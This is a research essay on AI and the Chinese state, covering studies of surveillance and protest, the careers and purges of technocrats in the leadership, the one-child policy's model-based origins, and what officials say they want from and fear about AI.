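The police purchases seem to have helped the companies too. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a restive area, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, many of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression more effective.

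### Surveillance and public spending

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) theorizes that surveillance lets a dictator spend less on welfare and other public goods. A dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to spend enough to keep everyone fairly content. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and cut this spending, because the others are unlikely to protest without them.

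Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that Beijing began to fund in 2001. Counties completed the system at different times, so he could compare changes in counties that had it with changes over the same period in counties that did not yet have it. Counties with the system spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. These results held when Xu used several methods to correct for the possibility that counties that feared unrest had installed the system sooner.

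Xu's results suggest that better information made the Chinese state more repressive and less generous. Some scholars had hoped that well-informed autocrats would instead respond to complaints with better policies. However, Golden Shield began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Street cameras were added later, and officials began to integrate facial recognition and other AI only after that. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of information in general, and AI is only one source of that information.

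Surveillance might also make people more obedient in everyday life, when no one is planning a protest. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that people who know they are being watched regulate themselves and each other, but that this effect fades as they get used to the cameras and learn what they can get away with. If so, studies done soon after a system is installed will overstate its lasting effect.

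### November 2022, and the risks to the regime

In November 2022, protests against zero-Covid spread to several cities within days, even though the government had been tracking people's movements through health apps for nearly three years and probably had more data on its citizens than any government in history. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a keyword filter to detect.

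The police were much more effective after the protest. Ryan and colleagues report that officers traced even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with police at the scene, then visited them at home and warned them never to protest again. This may well deter the next protest, but it came too late to stop this one from embarrassing the leadership. A national grievance can also bring out people who are not on any watch list.

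The health apps had already caused a scandal that summer. In June, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 people red, barring them from travel, to stop customers of several failing rural banks from protesting about their frozen savings. The public was furious, and the Party disciplined five officials. In July, a large crowd of depositors protested in the city anyway.

In a 2020 article in *International Affairs*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that AI brings the regime new risks as well as new tools. The Zhengzhou affair is an example, since officials misused a powerful tool and turned a local banking problem into a national one. Leaks are another risk. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people, and some of the people listed confirmed their details to reporters who called them. Foreign spies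 could presumably have taken the same data secretly.

Surveillance can also threaten the leaders. In 2011, according to press reports, officials loyal to Bo Xilai, the Party secretary of Chongqing, tapped a phone call to President Hu Jintao. Bo was removed from his post the following year. A national AI system that followed every official would be far more useful to a plotter than a wiretap. The Party also increasingly relies on private companies to build such systems, and those companies understand them better than most officials do.

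The evidence suggests that surveillance has helped local police contain unrest and has made repression cheaper. There is no good evidence that the regime would have fallen, or come close to falling, without AI. The Party was stable before it had facial recognition, and no study can observe how China would have fared without the technology.

### Which findings would hold with far more capable AI?

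Dependence on human censors is probably the first limit that better AI would remove. Keyword filters miss satire and coded speech, which language models already understand much better. Ryan and colleagues expect the remaining need for human reviewers to shrink. Someone would still have to decide what the Party wants to forbid, but a handful of officials could do that.

Facial recognition reduces unrest largely by taking away the anonymity of a crowd, and a more capable system would do the same. It is much less certain that the effect would be the same size, because Beraja and colleagues studied technology that is now at least seven years old, and protesters have since learned to cover their faces and avoid phones. A superintelligence could still identify them by combining many weak clues, such as gait, purchases and friends, which might make hiding practically impossible.

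All of these cases still required police officers and neighbourhood workers. The sociologist Han Zhang calls China's system a "two-layer panopticon", according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Information alone does not stop a protest, because someone local has to act on it, and rulers could rarely tell whether these people were doing their jobs. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, likewise describes digital technology merging with grassroots organisations. AI has already begun to change police staffing, since departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new ones desk jobs. More capable AI could do the desk jobs too, but the regime would still need officers to make arrests. None of the studies covers a crisis in which many officers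 might refuse.

Xu's finding may not hold at all for a state that owns a superintelligence. He limited his theory to dictatorships that do not live off natural resources, because it assumes that the government is short of money and has to choose between arresting people and buying them off. A superintelligence might make the state rich enough to do both easily. The cycle of repression and innovation also looks weaker. Police contracts gave facial-recognition firms money and probably large collections of face images, but the companies now building China's best models mainly need text, chips and researchers, which the police cannot supply.

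The software used in Xinjiang was crude, but the repression was severe and could have become worse without better AI. The campaign needed so many people that the Party was limited in where it could repeat it. Officials had to visit homes, enter data, staff checkpoints and guard camps, and few provinces could have spared the people. With an AI that gathered and assessed the same information by itself, the state would need far fewer people to extend Xinjiang's methods of surveillance to the whole country. It is unclear whether the leadership would want to, because a government that could accurately identify its real opponents might see less need to detain everyone else.

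## Who are China's technocrats, and what do their careers reward?

The Party's top few dozen leaders would make any decision to extend Xinjiang's methods to the whole country. When the Party chose its current Politburo in October 2022, about a third of the members had worked as scientists or engineers. Outsiders sometimes find this reassuring because they expect people with that background to care more about evidence than doctrine.

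In *Chinese Technocrats 2.0*, the political scientist Cheng Li (2022) defines a technocrat as a leader who trained in engineering or natural science and has worked in a technical profession. This definition excludes economists. It also excludes Xi, who has a degree in chemical engineering but never worked in the field. Cheng Li says some Western scholars treat technocrats as people without politics or ideology, which he thinks makes no sense in China. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, used a similar definition in *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022), but described technocrats as "more apolitical" than other officials.

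### Rise, fall and return

In 1982 only one government minister was a technocrat. Deng Xiaoping then recruited engineers for a decade, and by 1997 they held more than half the full seats on the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and ranks just below the Politburo. The table's figures up to 2017 are Cheng Li's, and those for 2022 come from MacroPolo's *Nanometers over GDP* (2023).

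| Party congress | General secretary | Technocrats among full Central Committee members | Technocrats in the Politburo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Hu Yaobang | 2% | – |
| 1987 | Zhao Ziyang | almost 20% | – |
| 1997 | Jiang Zemin | over 50% | – |
| 2002 | Hu Jintao | 45% | 18 of 24 |
| 2007 | Hu Jintao | 31% | 13 of 25 |
| 2012 | Xi Jinping | 22% | 4 of 25 |
| 2017 | Xi Jinping | 18% | 2 of 25 |
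| 2022 | Xi Jinping | 34% | 8 of 24 |

The number of technocrats did recover in 2022, but by less than it appears here, because MacroPolo counts more people as technocrats. It found four in the 2017 Politburo, where Cheng Li found two. It also reported that the number of technocrats on the Central Committee rose by 35% in 2022, which implies that they already held about a quarter of the seats in 2017.

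The number of technocrats in office fell throughout Hu Jintao's decade in power, though he was a hydraulic engineer and people often remember the period as the high point of technocracy. Many of the officials he promoted had risen through the Communist Youth League and had studied law, economics or Party affairs. The Cultural Revolution had also kept much of that generation out of university. Among provincial leaders, technocrats were scarcest in Hu's second term and began to return in Xi's second, when they received 17 of the 30 promotions from governor to provincial Party secretary (57%), compared with 14% in Hu's second. Technocrats were scarcest on the Central Committee later, in 2017, presumably because many of its members come from provincial posts.

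Xi's technocrats also have different skills from their predecessors. Those of Jiang's and Hu's generations mostly studied electrical or hydraulic engineering, several of them in the Soviet Union, and then lost years of practice to Mao's political campaigns. Xi's tend to come from aerospace, nuclear power and advanced manufacturing. Most have graduate degrees, and several ran very large state companies before they held government office. Their rise fits Xi's campaign to make China independent of foreign technology, which became more urgent as the United States restricted exports of advanced chips.

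### The class of 2022

Analysts disagree about how many scientists joined the Politburo in 2022, but mainly because they are counting different things. Yu (2023), in *China’s new scientists*, a Chatham House paper, counts five:

- Ma Xingrui, who ran CASC, the main state space company, and commanded the Chang'e 3 mission to the Moon.
- Yuan Jiajun, Ma's deputy at CASC, who took charge of China's crewed spaceflight programme at around the age of 40.
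- Zhang Guoqing, who spent a quarter of a century at the arms maker Norinco and lived in Tehran from 1989 to 1993, when China was under Western sanctions.
- Li Ganjie, a nuclear engineer who directed the national nuclear safety agency.
- Chen Jining, an environmental engineer who lived in Britain for ten years and became president of Tsinghua University.

Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* also counts five, but it focuses on the military industry, so it drops Chen and adds Liu Guozhong, who studied artillery. Liu is a marginal case because he spent only about three years in the arms industry before entering local politics. Ding and Tang (2024), in *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, require a career in a defence company or at one of seven defence universities. That excludes both Li Ganjie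 and Chen and leaves four. MacroPolo counts anyone who trained and worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Its total is eight and includes Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science.

The broad count better measures how much technical knowledge the leadership has, while the narrow one is more useful for judging whether these men form a faction. Ding and Tang think the men might become one, because they attended the same few universities and spent decades in an industry that rarely deals with outsiders. Ding and Tang did not yet call the group a faction when they wrote, and none of the four had reached the Standing Committee by then.

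None of the six men on the three shorter lists had a background in computing. The senior official closest to being an AI specialist is probably Huai Jinpeng, a computer scientist who became education minister in 2021.

### Growth, loyalty and nanometres

For years, the most popular explanation of China's boom was that the Party ran a tournament in which provincial leaders competed to produce economic growth and Beijing promoted the winners. If this were true, it would suggest that the Party selects people for competence.

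In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu tested whether economic growth helped officials rise. They collected the biographies of Central Committee members and ranked them at each congress from 1982 to 2002. They ranked members mostly by office, with Politburo members above ordinary members. They ranked alternate members, who attend but cannot vote, by the order in which the Party lists them, which reflects the votes they received. Economic growth in an official's province made no detectable difference at any of the congresses. Ties to top leaders, education and the amount of tax a province collected all helped. The leadership could use tax revenue immediately, whereas growth mostly benefited the province.

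Later studies found a larger role for performance. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) studied provincial leaders and found that growth raised the chance of promotion only for those who had once worked with a member of the Standing Committee. A plausible reason is that a leader wants able subordinates only if he can trust them, since an able enemy is more dangerous than an incompetent one. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) compared levels of government and found that growth mattered more for county officials than for those higher up. This could explain much of the disagreement between studies. If the Party filters out poor managers early, those who reach provincial office will all be fairly competent, and the Party will choose between them by loyalty. However, Michael Wiebe (2024) reanalysed several studies of prefecture leaders and found no robust evidence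 that growth helped them.

Most of these data predate Xi. *Nanometers over GDP* argues that he now promotes officials for securing technologies, such as chips with features a few nanometres wide, rather than for producing growth. Three-quarters of technocrats leading provinces kept their Central Committee seats in 2022, compared with a third of non-technocrats. By 2023, 25 of China's 31 provinces had a technocrat as Party secretary or governor, up from 11 in 2017. MacroPolo's best individual example is Zhang Guoqing, who championed the robot maker Siasun when he ran Liaoning province and then became a vice premier.

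These figures show that the Party prefers people with technical backgrounds, but not that it rewards technical results. Testing that would require comparing technocrats whose provinces made breakthroughs with those whose provinces did not. Age could explain part of the difference in who kept their seats, if more non-technocrats were due to retire. An official whose promotion depends on technology also has a reason to exaggerate breakthroughs as well as achieve them, just as officials in the growth years had a reason to inflate GDP figures. Wuhan's government wasted billions on a chip company whose founder turned out to be a fraud.

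Loyalty remains a condition of entry. According to Asia Society, the authorities investigate students' political backgrounds before admitting them to military engineering schools, and again when graduates join the industry. Zhang Guoqing and Li Ganjie both joined the Party in their third year at university. Yu describes all five scientists on her list as Xi's protégés. The old Party phrase for people who are both politically loyal and technically skilled is "red and expert", and everyone in the present Politburo has had to be loyal.

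### Ding Xuexiang

A technocrat's career can involve little science, as Ding Xuexiang's does. He studied metal forging at what Shih, in his interview with Patel, called a second-tier institute, and joined the Shanghai Materials Research Institute in 1982. His 17 years there easily meet Cheng Li's definition of a technocrat, but Xinhua's *Ding Xuexiang* (2017), his official biography, lists him as a researcher only until 1984. He then helped run the institute's general office and its Youth League branch, and later headed its publicity department. He returned to his old research section for two years as its head before rising to run the institute. The rest of his career was in government and Party administration, with posts in personnel, in a Shanghai district and in the city's Party headquarters.

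Ding's prospects changed in 2007, when Xi spent about seven months as Party secretary of Shanghai and Ding was a senior aide in the Party headquarters there. Although Ding worked for Xi only briefly before serving his successors in Shanghai, he moved to Beijing in 2013 to help run Xi's office, and by 2017 he controlled it. Shih asked people in Shanghai why Xi trusted Ding so much, and nobody knew. Shih guesses that Ding gave Xi information about other Shanghai leaders, many of whom owed their careers to Jiang Zemin. The guess is reasonable, but Shih also pointed out that many people have done this for Xi.

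Shih got one of Ding's posts wrong, as far as official sources show. He told Patel that since 2022 Ding had headed the Cyberspace Administration, the office that runs the cybersecurity commission from day to day. *Cyber sector authority undergoes reshuffle* (Cao, 2018), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that Zhuang Rongwen had become its head, and Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026) still gives him that title in June 2026. Ding does seem to have some role in cybersecurity. Xinhua's *Xi stresses advancing high-quality development of cybersecurity, informatization work* (2023) reports that he read out Xi's instruction at a national meeting in July 2023, but that Cai Qi, another member of the Standing Committee, gave the main speech.

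South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* reported in 2024 that Ding leads the science and technology commission. But Zhuang and Cai may be more involved than Ding in how the Party controls AI once it is in use. In the same article, the analyst Neil Thomas described Xi's style as "delegated centralisation", in which Xi hands tasks to trusted aides but keeps all the authority.

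Shih still ranked Ding in the top quarter of China's leaders to put in charge of AI, mainly for his political skill and his long experience with companies and foreign trade in Shanghai. Ding's Davos remarks about brakes fit a careful administrator's career at least as well as an engineer's.

### A missile scientist and the one-child policy

The best-documented example of technical reasoning serving the Party's goals predates all of these men's careers. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the one-child policy partly to Song Jian, a missile-guidance expert. Song had studied in the Soviet Union and was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme. According to Yu, Qian later also helped groom Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun.

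The goal came from the leadership. In the late 1970s Deng wanted income per person to reach about $1,000 by the year 2000, and fewer people would make that easier. The Party also believed that a socialist state should plan births as it planned the output of steel. On a trip to Europe in 1978, Song came across work that applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, to population. He and his colleagues adapted it for China. The heart of such a model is an equation for the number of births in a given year:

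Births = *β* × Σ *h*(*a*) × *W*(*a*)

Here *W*(*a*) is the number of women of age *a*, *h*(*a*) is the share of a woman's children that she typically has at that age, and *β* is the average number of children per woman. Each step of the model ages everyone by a year, removes those who die and adds the births. Song treated *β* as a quantity that the controller sets, like the angle of a rudder, whereas a demographer would try to explain it, since it depends on millions of couples.

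The model projected a population of more than four billion in 2080 if women averaged three births each (*β* = 3), as they did in the mid-1970s, and about 2.1 billion if they averaged 2.3. If every woman had one child from the mid-1980s, the population would peak at just over a billion early in the twenty-first century and fall to about 370 million by 2080. Song's group put the ideal population at 650 to 700 million. Getting close to that within a century would require most couples to stop at one child, and in September 1980 the Party asked its members to do so in an open letter.

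Song's arithmetic was sound for the assumptions he made. With one child per couple, each generation is about half the size of the last. But the model left out how people would respond, especially that couples limited to one child might abort or abandon girls. It also forecast a hundred years ahead from birth rates that had just fallen sharply. Chinese women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by the end of the decade, before the one-child policy existed. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial Party school, argued at the time for letting couples have two children, several years apart. The government later let him try this in one rural county, and the birth rate there stayed low.

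Greenhalgh argues that Song prevailed partly because he was a missile scientist. The Party had abolished social science in the 1950s and persecuted its scholars, so the few people who studied population did their calculations by hand. Mao had protected the missile scientists, who had computers, prestige and access to the leadership. Politicians who could not follow the mathematics were inclined to trust the men who had developed China's weapons.

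The sociologists Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai disputed her account in 2015. They argued that senior leaders were already pushing for one child per family before Song's projections reached them, so his work justified the policy more than it caused it. On either account, the equations made a political choice look like a technical necessity, which made it harder for opponents to object. Officials sterilised more than 20 million people in 1983 alone, many by force. Song became a state councillor and ran the national science commission for more than a decade. The government did not allow all couples a second child until 2016, and the population began to shrink in 2022.

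Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, treats the one-child policy as typical of what he calls an engineering state. In *Breakneck* (2025), he contrasts China, whose leaders solve problems by building, with the United States, a society of lawyers that is better at blocking things. He credits the engineers with China's railways and solar panels, but argues that they also treat people as material to shape, and he sees zero-Covid as another result of that approach.

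His description of how the Chinese state behaves is persuasive, but the leaders' training does not explain it well. When the leadership adopted and defended zero-Covid, technocrats held two of the 25 Politburo seats by Cheng Li's count and none on the Standing Committee. Mao, who trained as a schoolteacher, tried to remake society on a larger scale than any engineer has since. Taiwan had many engineers in high office in the 1970s and 1980s, including an electrical engineer as premier, and it became a democracy soon afterwards. China and the Soviet Union each had a ruling party that could experiment on the public without courts, elections or a free press to restrain it. Technical training may make leaders more confident in such schemes, but the lack of opposition lets them carry the schemes out.

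### The purges of 2025 and 2026

Ma Xingrui is awaiting trial four years after his promotion. He left his post as Party secretary of Xinjiang in 2025, and the authorities announced an investigation into him in April 2026. The Party expelled him in July, and prosecutors said on 5 November that they had charged him with taking bribes in his aerospace, Guangdong and Politburo posts, according to EFE's *La Fiscalía china acusa de recibir sobornos al exmiembro del Politburó* (2026). He was the third member of this Politburo to come under investigation, after He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, the two generals directly below Xi in the military command.

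On 29 October 2026, the Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions. The Party had confirmed 14 in October 2025, then the most since 2017. The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* quotes an estimate by the political scientist Chen Gang that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members, which has not happened since Mao's time. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri* cites BBC figures of 35 expulsions in Xi's first term, five in his second and 51 in his third. The Central Military Commission has shrunk from seven active members to two, including Xi.

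Many defence scientists and managers have been purged. A Bloomberg tally, cited in Freedom Bunker's blog post *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), includes a former industry minister and former heads of companies that build China's rockets, missiles and warships. *Trzęsienie ziemi w chińskiej armii. "Lecą" kolejne głowy*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reports that in February the legislature removed a former head of the academy that designs the country's nuclear weapons.

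It is hard to say whether technocrats have fallen more often than other officials. Ding and Tang list 15 current Central Committee members with careers in the defence industry, and at least three of them, also a fifth, have fallen: Ma, the former industry minister Jin Zhuanglong and Lei Fanpei, a former chairman of CASC. But the army accounted for 16 of the 33 expulsions in October, so the rate for civilians was probably lower than a fifth, and the defence technocrats may have fallen somewhat more often than their civilian colleagues. With only 15 people, one case more or less would change the answer.

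The charges may well be true. Arms programmes involve huge secret budgets, and Semafor's *Xi steps up corruption purge* observes that illicit money now comes from technology because that is where Xi has directed the country's wealth. But a leader who tolerates corruption in his friends can also use it to remove them once he stops trusting them, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular official fell because of corruption or because he lost Xi's trust. Chen Gang stressed that the Party had promoted these people in 2022, after a decade of Xi's own campaign against corruption. So either its checks on their honesty and loyalty failed, or Xi changed his mind about them. Either way, their expertise did not protect them, even though Xi says that China's future depends on technology.

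### Different values, or different skills?

A country's scientists can hold different values from its rulers. In the 1980s the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi told Chinese students that democracy was a right, not a gift from above. The Party expelled him in 1987, and he died in the United States. A survey of Chinese scientists might still find many who agree with him, but they would not be in the Politburo. Similarly, Shih said that some people who suffered in the Cultural Revolution concluded that China must liberalise, and that many of them left for America. But he thinks Xi learned from that period never to be on the losing side.

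The Party therefore chooses which technically trained people reach the top, and we can probably learn more about their values from that choice than from their degrees. Yu similarly warns that their years abroad do not show that they came home with different political beliefs. In Xinjiang, Ma replaced the career official who had overseen the mass detentions. Asia Society describes Ma's time there as an effort to revive the economy alongside "continuous, harsh political repression". He could not have ended the repression on his own authority, so his record is weak evidence of his private beliefs. It does show that the Party could put a space scientist in charge of Xinjiang and get the policy it wanted.

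There is much better evidence that technocrats have different skills. Someone who has commanded a space mission knows how to coordinate thousands of specialists and test a system that must not fail. Those skills would help a government build a superintelligence and perhaps keep it under control. But Shih told Patel that a Chinese official with a doctorate in nuclear engineering may never have studied how a market works, because the only subject every student must take is the government's ideology. Song Jian's case suggests that technocrats can also mistake a quantity in a model for one the government can safely control.

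Those skills are useful only if engineers and officials report what they find. Unlike a rocket explosion on the launch pad, a flaw in an AI system may go unnoticed until long after the people who tested it have taken credit for its success. An official who noticed such a flaw in a project that Xi favoured would have to weigh the danger it posed against the risk of meeting the same fate as colleagues who lost his trust.

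## What do China's leaders and their advisers want from AI, and what do they fear?

Officials who might hide a project's flaws from Xi also have reason to hide their opinions from the public, so their published statements about AI need careful reading. The rank of the source matters most. All ministries must carry out the five-year plans and Xi's instructions, but a minister's article mainly shows what his own ministry wants. A commentary in the Party press may show only what the editors thought was safe to print.

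Repeated wording is another clue. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. A commentator on Qiushi's website used the phrase a week later, and Xi used it again with Trump in November. It is now clearly the official line, but an official who repeats it may never have thought about how to control a machine more intelligent than humans. Spending is harder to fake than words, because it leaves less money for other things, such as pensions, but published figures leave out secret projects.

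Experts outside government can speak more freely, but only on some subjects. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu wrote that AI might lead to communism and much higher living standards, then broke off because he was worried about the censors. The risks go beyond censorship. In 2024 Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at a state think tank, disappeared from public view after reportedly criticising Xi's handling of the economy in a private chat group. Chinese scientists who can warn that machines may exterminate humanity still cannot safely ask whether the Party should control such machines, so we can infer almost nothing about their views on that question from the lack of public debate.

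### Does Beijing want AGI or wide adoption?

Western specialists usually say that Beijing wants AI in as many factories, offices and laboratories as possible and cares much less about reaching AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, thinks China's leaders now care more about AI than any other technology, but value it because it improves other industries, while Americans treat every new result as a sign of how close AGI is (interviewed in Derek Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI*, 2026, a collection of interviews). Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, however, have argued that AGI has become central to the Party's strategy.

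The highest-ranking texts mostly support Sheehan. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications, and the published summary did not mention AGI. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, which aims for over 70% take-up of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 promises to "deepen and expand" AI+, in a passage quoted in Yang's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What we need more as AI grows stronger") (2026). According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), the industries of the future listed in the Party's recommendations for the plan included quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI (AI in robots and other machines), but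 not AGI.

Some official texts support Jamestown's view. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing AGI, and several cities then wrote plans with the term in their titles. But the instruction came five months after ChatGPT's release, and Chinese officials use the term loosely, so the Politburo may only have meant chatbots.

A better argument for Jamestown's view comes from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes. She finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, from robots that learn by acting in the physical world, rather than from software that rapidly improves itself. If they are right, a policy of putting robots into factories also helps China reach AGI, even if officials don't describe it that way. She adds that each country's vision of AGI suits its existing strengths, since China is strong in robotics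 and short of advanced chips.

The spending looks more like a rather wasteful drive for adoption than a race to AGI. The state planning agency cites estimates that China will invest 4 trillion yuan (about $575 billion) in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). But at the end of June more than a quarter of the country's data-centre racks were empty. Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, complained in November that some centres built by local-government companies had bought cheaper chips that could not keep up with large models, while advanced computing power remained scarce. Many older centres are also physically unsuitable for AI servers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably gather its best chips in a few laboratories, but China's local governments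 have spread chips across many data centres.

Xi's own complaints have been about waste. At his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but warned provinces against reckless spending (TechRadar, *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*, 2026). He repeated the warning in October, on a visit to a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. Study Times echoed the warning a day after the authorities announced an investigation of Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, a supporter of technology companies.

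Companies pay for much of China's frontier research, so public spending is an incomplete measure of it. In February 2025, for example, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. There could also be a secret state project. On the available evidence, though, AGI is not central to the Party's strategy. The leadership wants growth, independence from foreign technology and military strength, and it expects AI to help with all of them. Many of the companies want AGI, and the state supplies them with electricity, engineers and customers because it wants AI to be widely used. If the leaders decided to make AGI a priority, they would already have much of what they needed except the chips.

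Party theorists also give a doctrinal reason for preferring adoption. Yang, writing in a magazine that Qiushi publishes, calls AI a new "tool of production" in the Marxist sense, without consciousness or values of its own. He says people really want a technical system that extends human abilities and "the will of society", not a separate mind. He also mocks the West for piling up chips and electricity, which he calls an aesthetic of brute force. China lacks the chips to compete that way, which may partly explain his scorn. But leaders who think of AI as a tool will worry mostly about who controls it.

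### Control tightens when the leaders feel strong

How much freedom the Party gives AI companies seems to depend on how confident its leaders feel. The Carnegie Endowment's study of Chinese AI policy found that they tighten control when they think China's technology is strong and the economy healthy, and loosen it when they feel China is behind. After 2017, when Beijing set out to catch up with the United States, it left companies fairly free. By about 2020 the leaders felt more confident, and regulators wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes during the wider campaign against technology companies. ChatGPT then shook that confidence, and regulators loosened control again, softening the 2023 rules.

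Later events fit the pattern reasonably well. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored confidence, and in 2026 the government issued its rules for AI companions. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Ten days later, Xi gave his sharpest warning yet about AI. That same week, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which alarmed American competitors.

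But AI also became more dangerous over the same period, so the leaders might have tightened control however confident they felt. Two or three swings in a decade are too few to tell the explanations apart. In November a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would soon panic over AI and clamp down on its companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* called this fiction and described Chinese policy as steady and well considered. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it would probably have published this whether or not a clampdown was coming.

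If the pattern is real, the Party will be least strict when it believes it is losing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Washington meant the restriction to slow China down, but it could persuade Beijing to let its companies take more risks.

### What the leaders fear

Chinese warnings about AI cover several dangers that call for different remedies. The Party could lose power, many people could lose their jobs, or AI systems could stop obeying anyone. An official who says that AI must be "safe and controllable" could have any of these in mind.

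**Threats to Party rule.** The plainest warning that AI threatens Party rule comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. On 13 September he published an article in the internet regulator's magazine in which, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026), he warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), published in a French journal, translates the article and comments that the Party worries above all about losing its control of politics. Chen's job is to find threats to the Party, so he would probably stress this danger whatever his colleagues thought. Still, nobody of comparable rank has written as prominently about unemployment caused by AI.

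Fu Xiaoqiang heads a research institute with ties to Chen's ministry. In a front-page article for Study Times in November, which Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) summarises, he worried that deepfakes and biased algorithms could damage social trust, alter the public mood and distort the state's decisions. He wants to respond with more AI, in the form of a national network that combines data from many agencies and watches in real time for financial, technological and biological threats, under stronger central leadership by the Party. Someone who mainly fears for the Party has good reason to want such a system, though people who fear a machine that nobody controls might hesitate to build it.

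**Social harm.** When Xi tells foreign audiences that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor, he is mostly concerned about poorer countries. Former officials are blunter about what could happen in China. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, told the Boao Forum in March 2026 that the government could not leave AI entirely to the market, because of AI's effect on jobs. According to HK01's *AI是帶來棄民問題還是普遍有錢有閒？*, she described a city that wanted a machine to do the work of its lowest-paid residents, and asked how those people would live. She advised great caution with any AI that replaces workers without making the product better or cleaner.

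In *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*, Zhou explains how AI could shrink an economy while making it more productive. A company that replaces its staff with software stops paying wages and rent, which were other people's income. If it saves 100 yuan and its owners spend only 40, demand falls by 60 yuan unless AI creates at least that much new income elsewhere. Zhou doubts that the owners would share their gains willingly, and the state already has to pay for debt, pensions and healthcare. He recommends letting farmers trade their land and removing restrictions on business.

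Neither of them speaks for the leadership. Zhou left the Central Party School's research office in 2010 and had earlier organised a report calling for looser political control, so he belongs to a reformist tradition that has lost influence under Xi. But job losses could still matter to the leaders, because large numbers of unemployed people might protest.

### Official language on loss of control

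Chinese leaders have become much more explicit about loss of control since January 2025, when Ding Xuexiang talked about brakes at Davos. He also warned there that reckless competition between countries would create a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this warning. It is a memo by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China would cooperate, so the memo is useful evidence of what people said, but not of how typical their views are.

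On 8 July 2026 Xi told a meeting of China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The warning was a small part of the speech. Later that month, Global Times' *Decoding the Book of Xi Jinping* (2026) instead quoted his call for self-reliance and his goal of making China a leading country in science and technology by 2035.

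Xi went further on 17 July, at his first appearance at the World AI Conference. He asked how people should live with machines that think, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the divide keeps growing (ECNS, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026). According to MIRI's memo, he said that because AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

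The speech was also about development and diplomacy. In Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), his first point is to encourage open-source AI, and his second is control. The two are hard to combine, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers. A host of the podcast ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* noticed that Xi seemed liveliest when he said "open source". A guest thought that the passages on culture and inclusion were clearly for developing countries, whose support China wants. Lower-ranking writers have since used the speech to suit their own interests. For example, *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026) ("Bridge the digital and intelligence divide"), by two scholars from Zhejiang, quotes all four of Xi's questions and then explains how China could help poorer countries with training and infrastructure.

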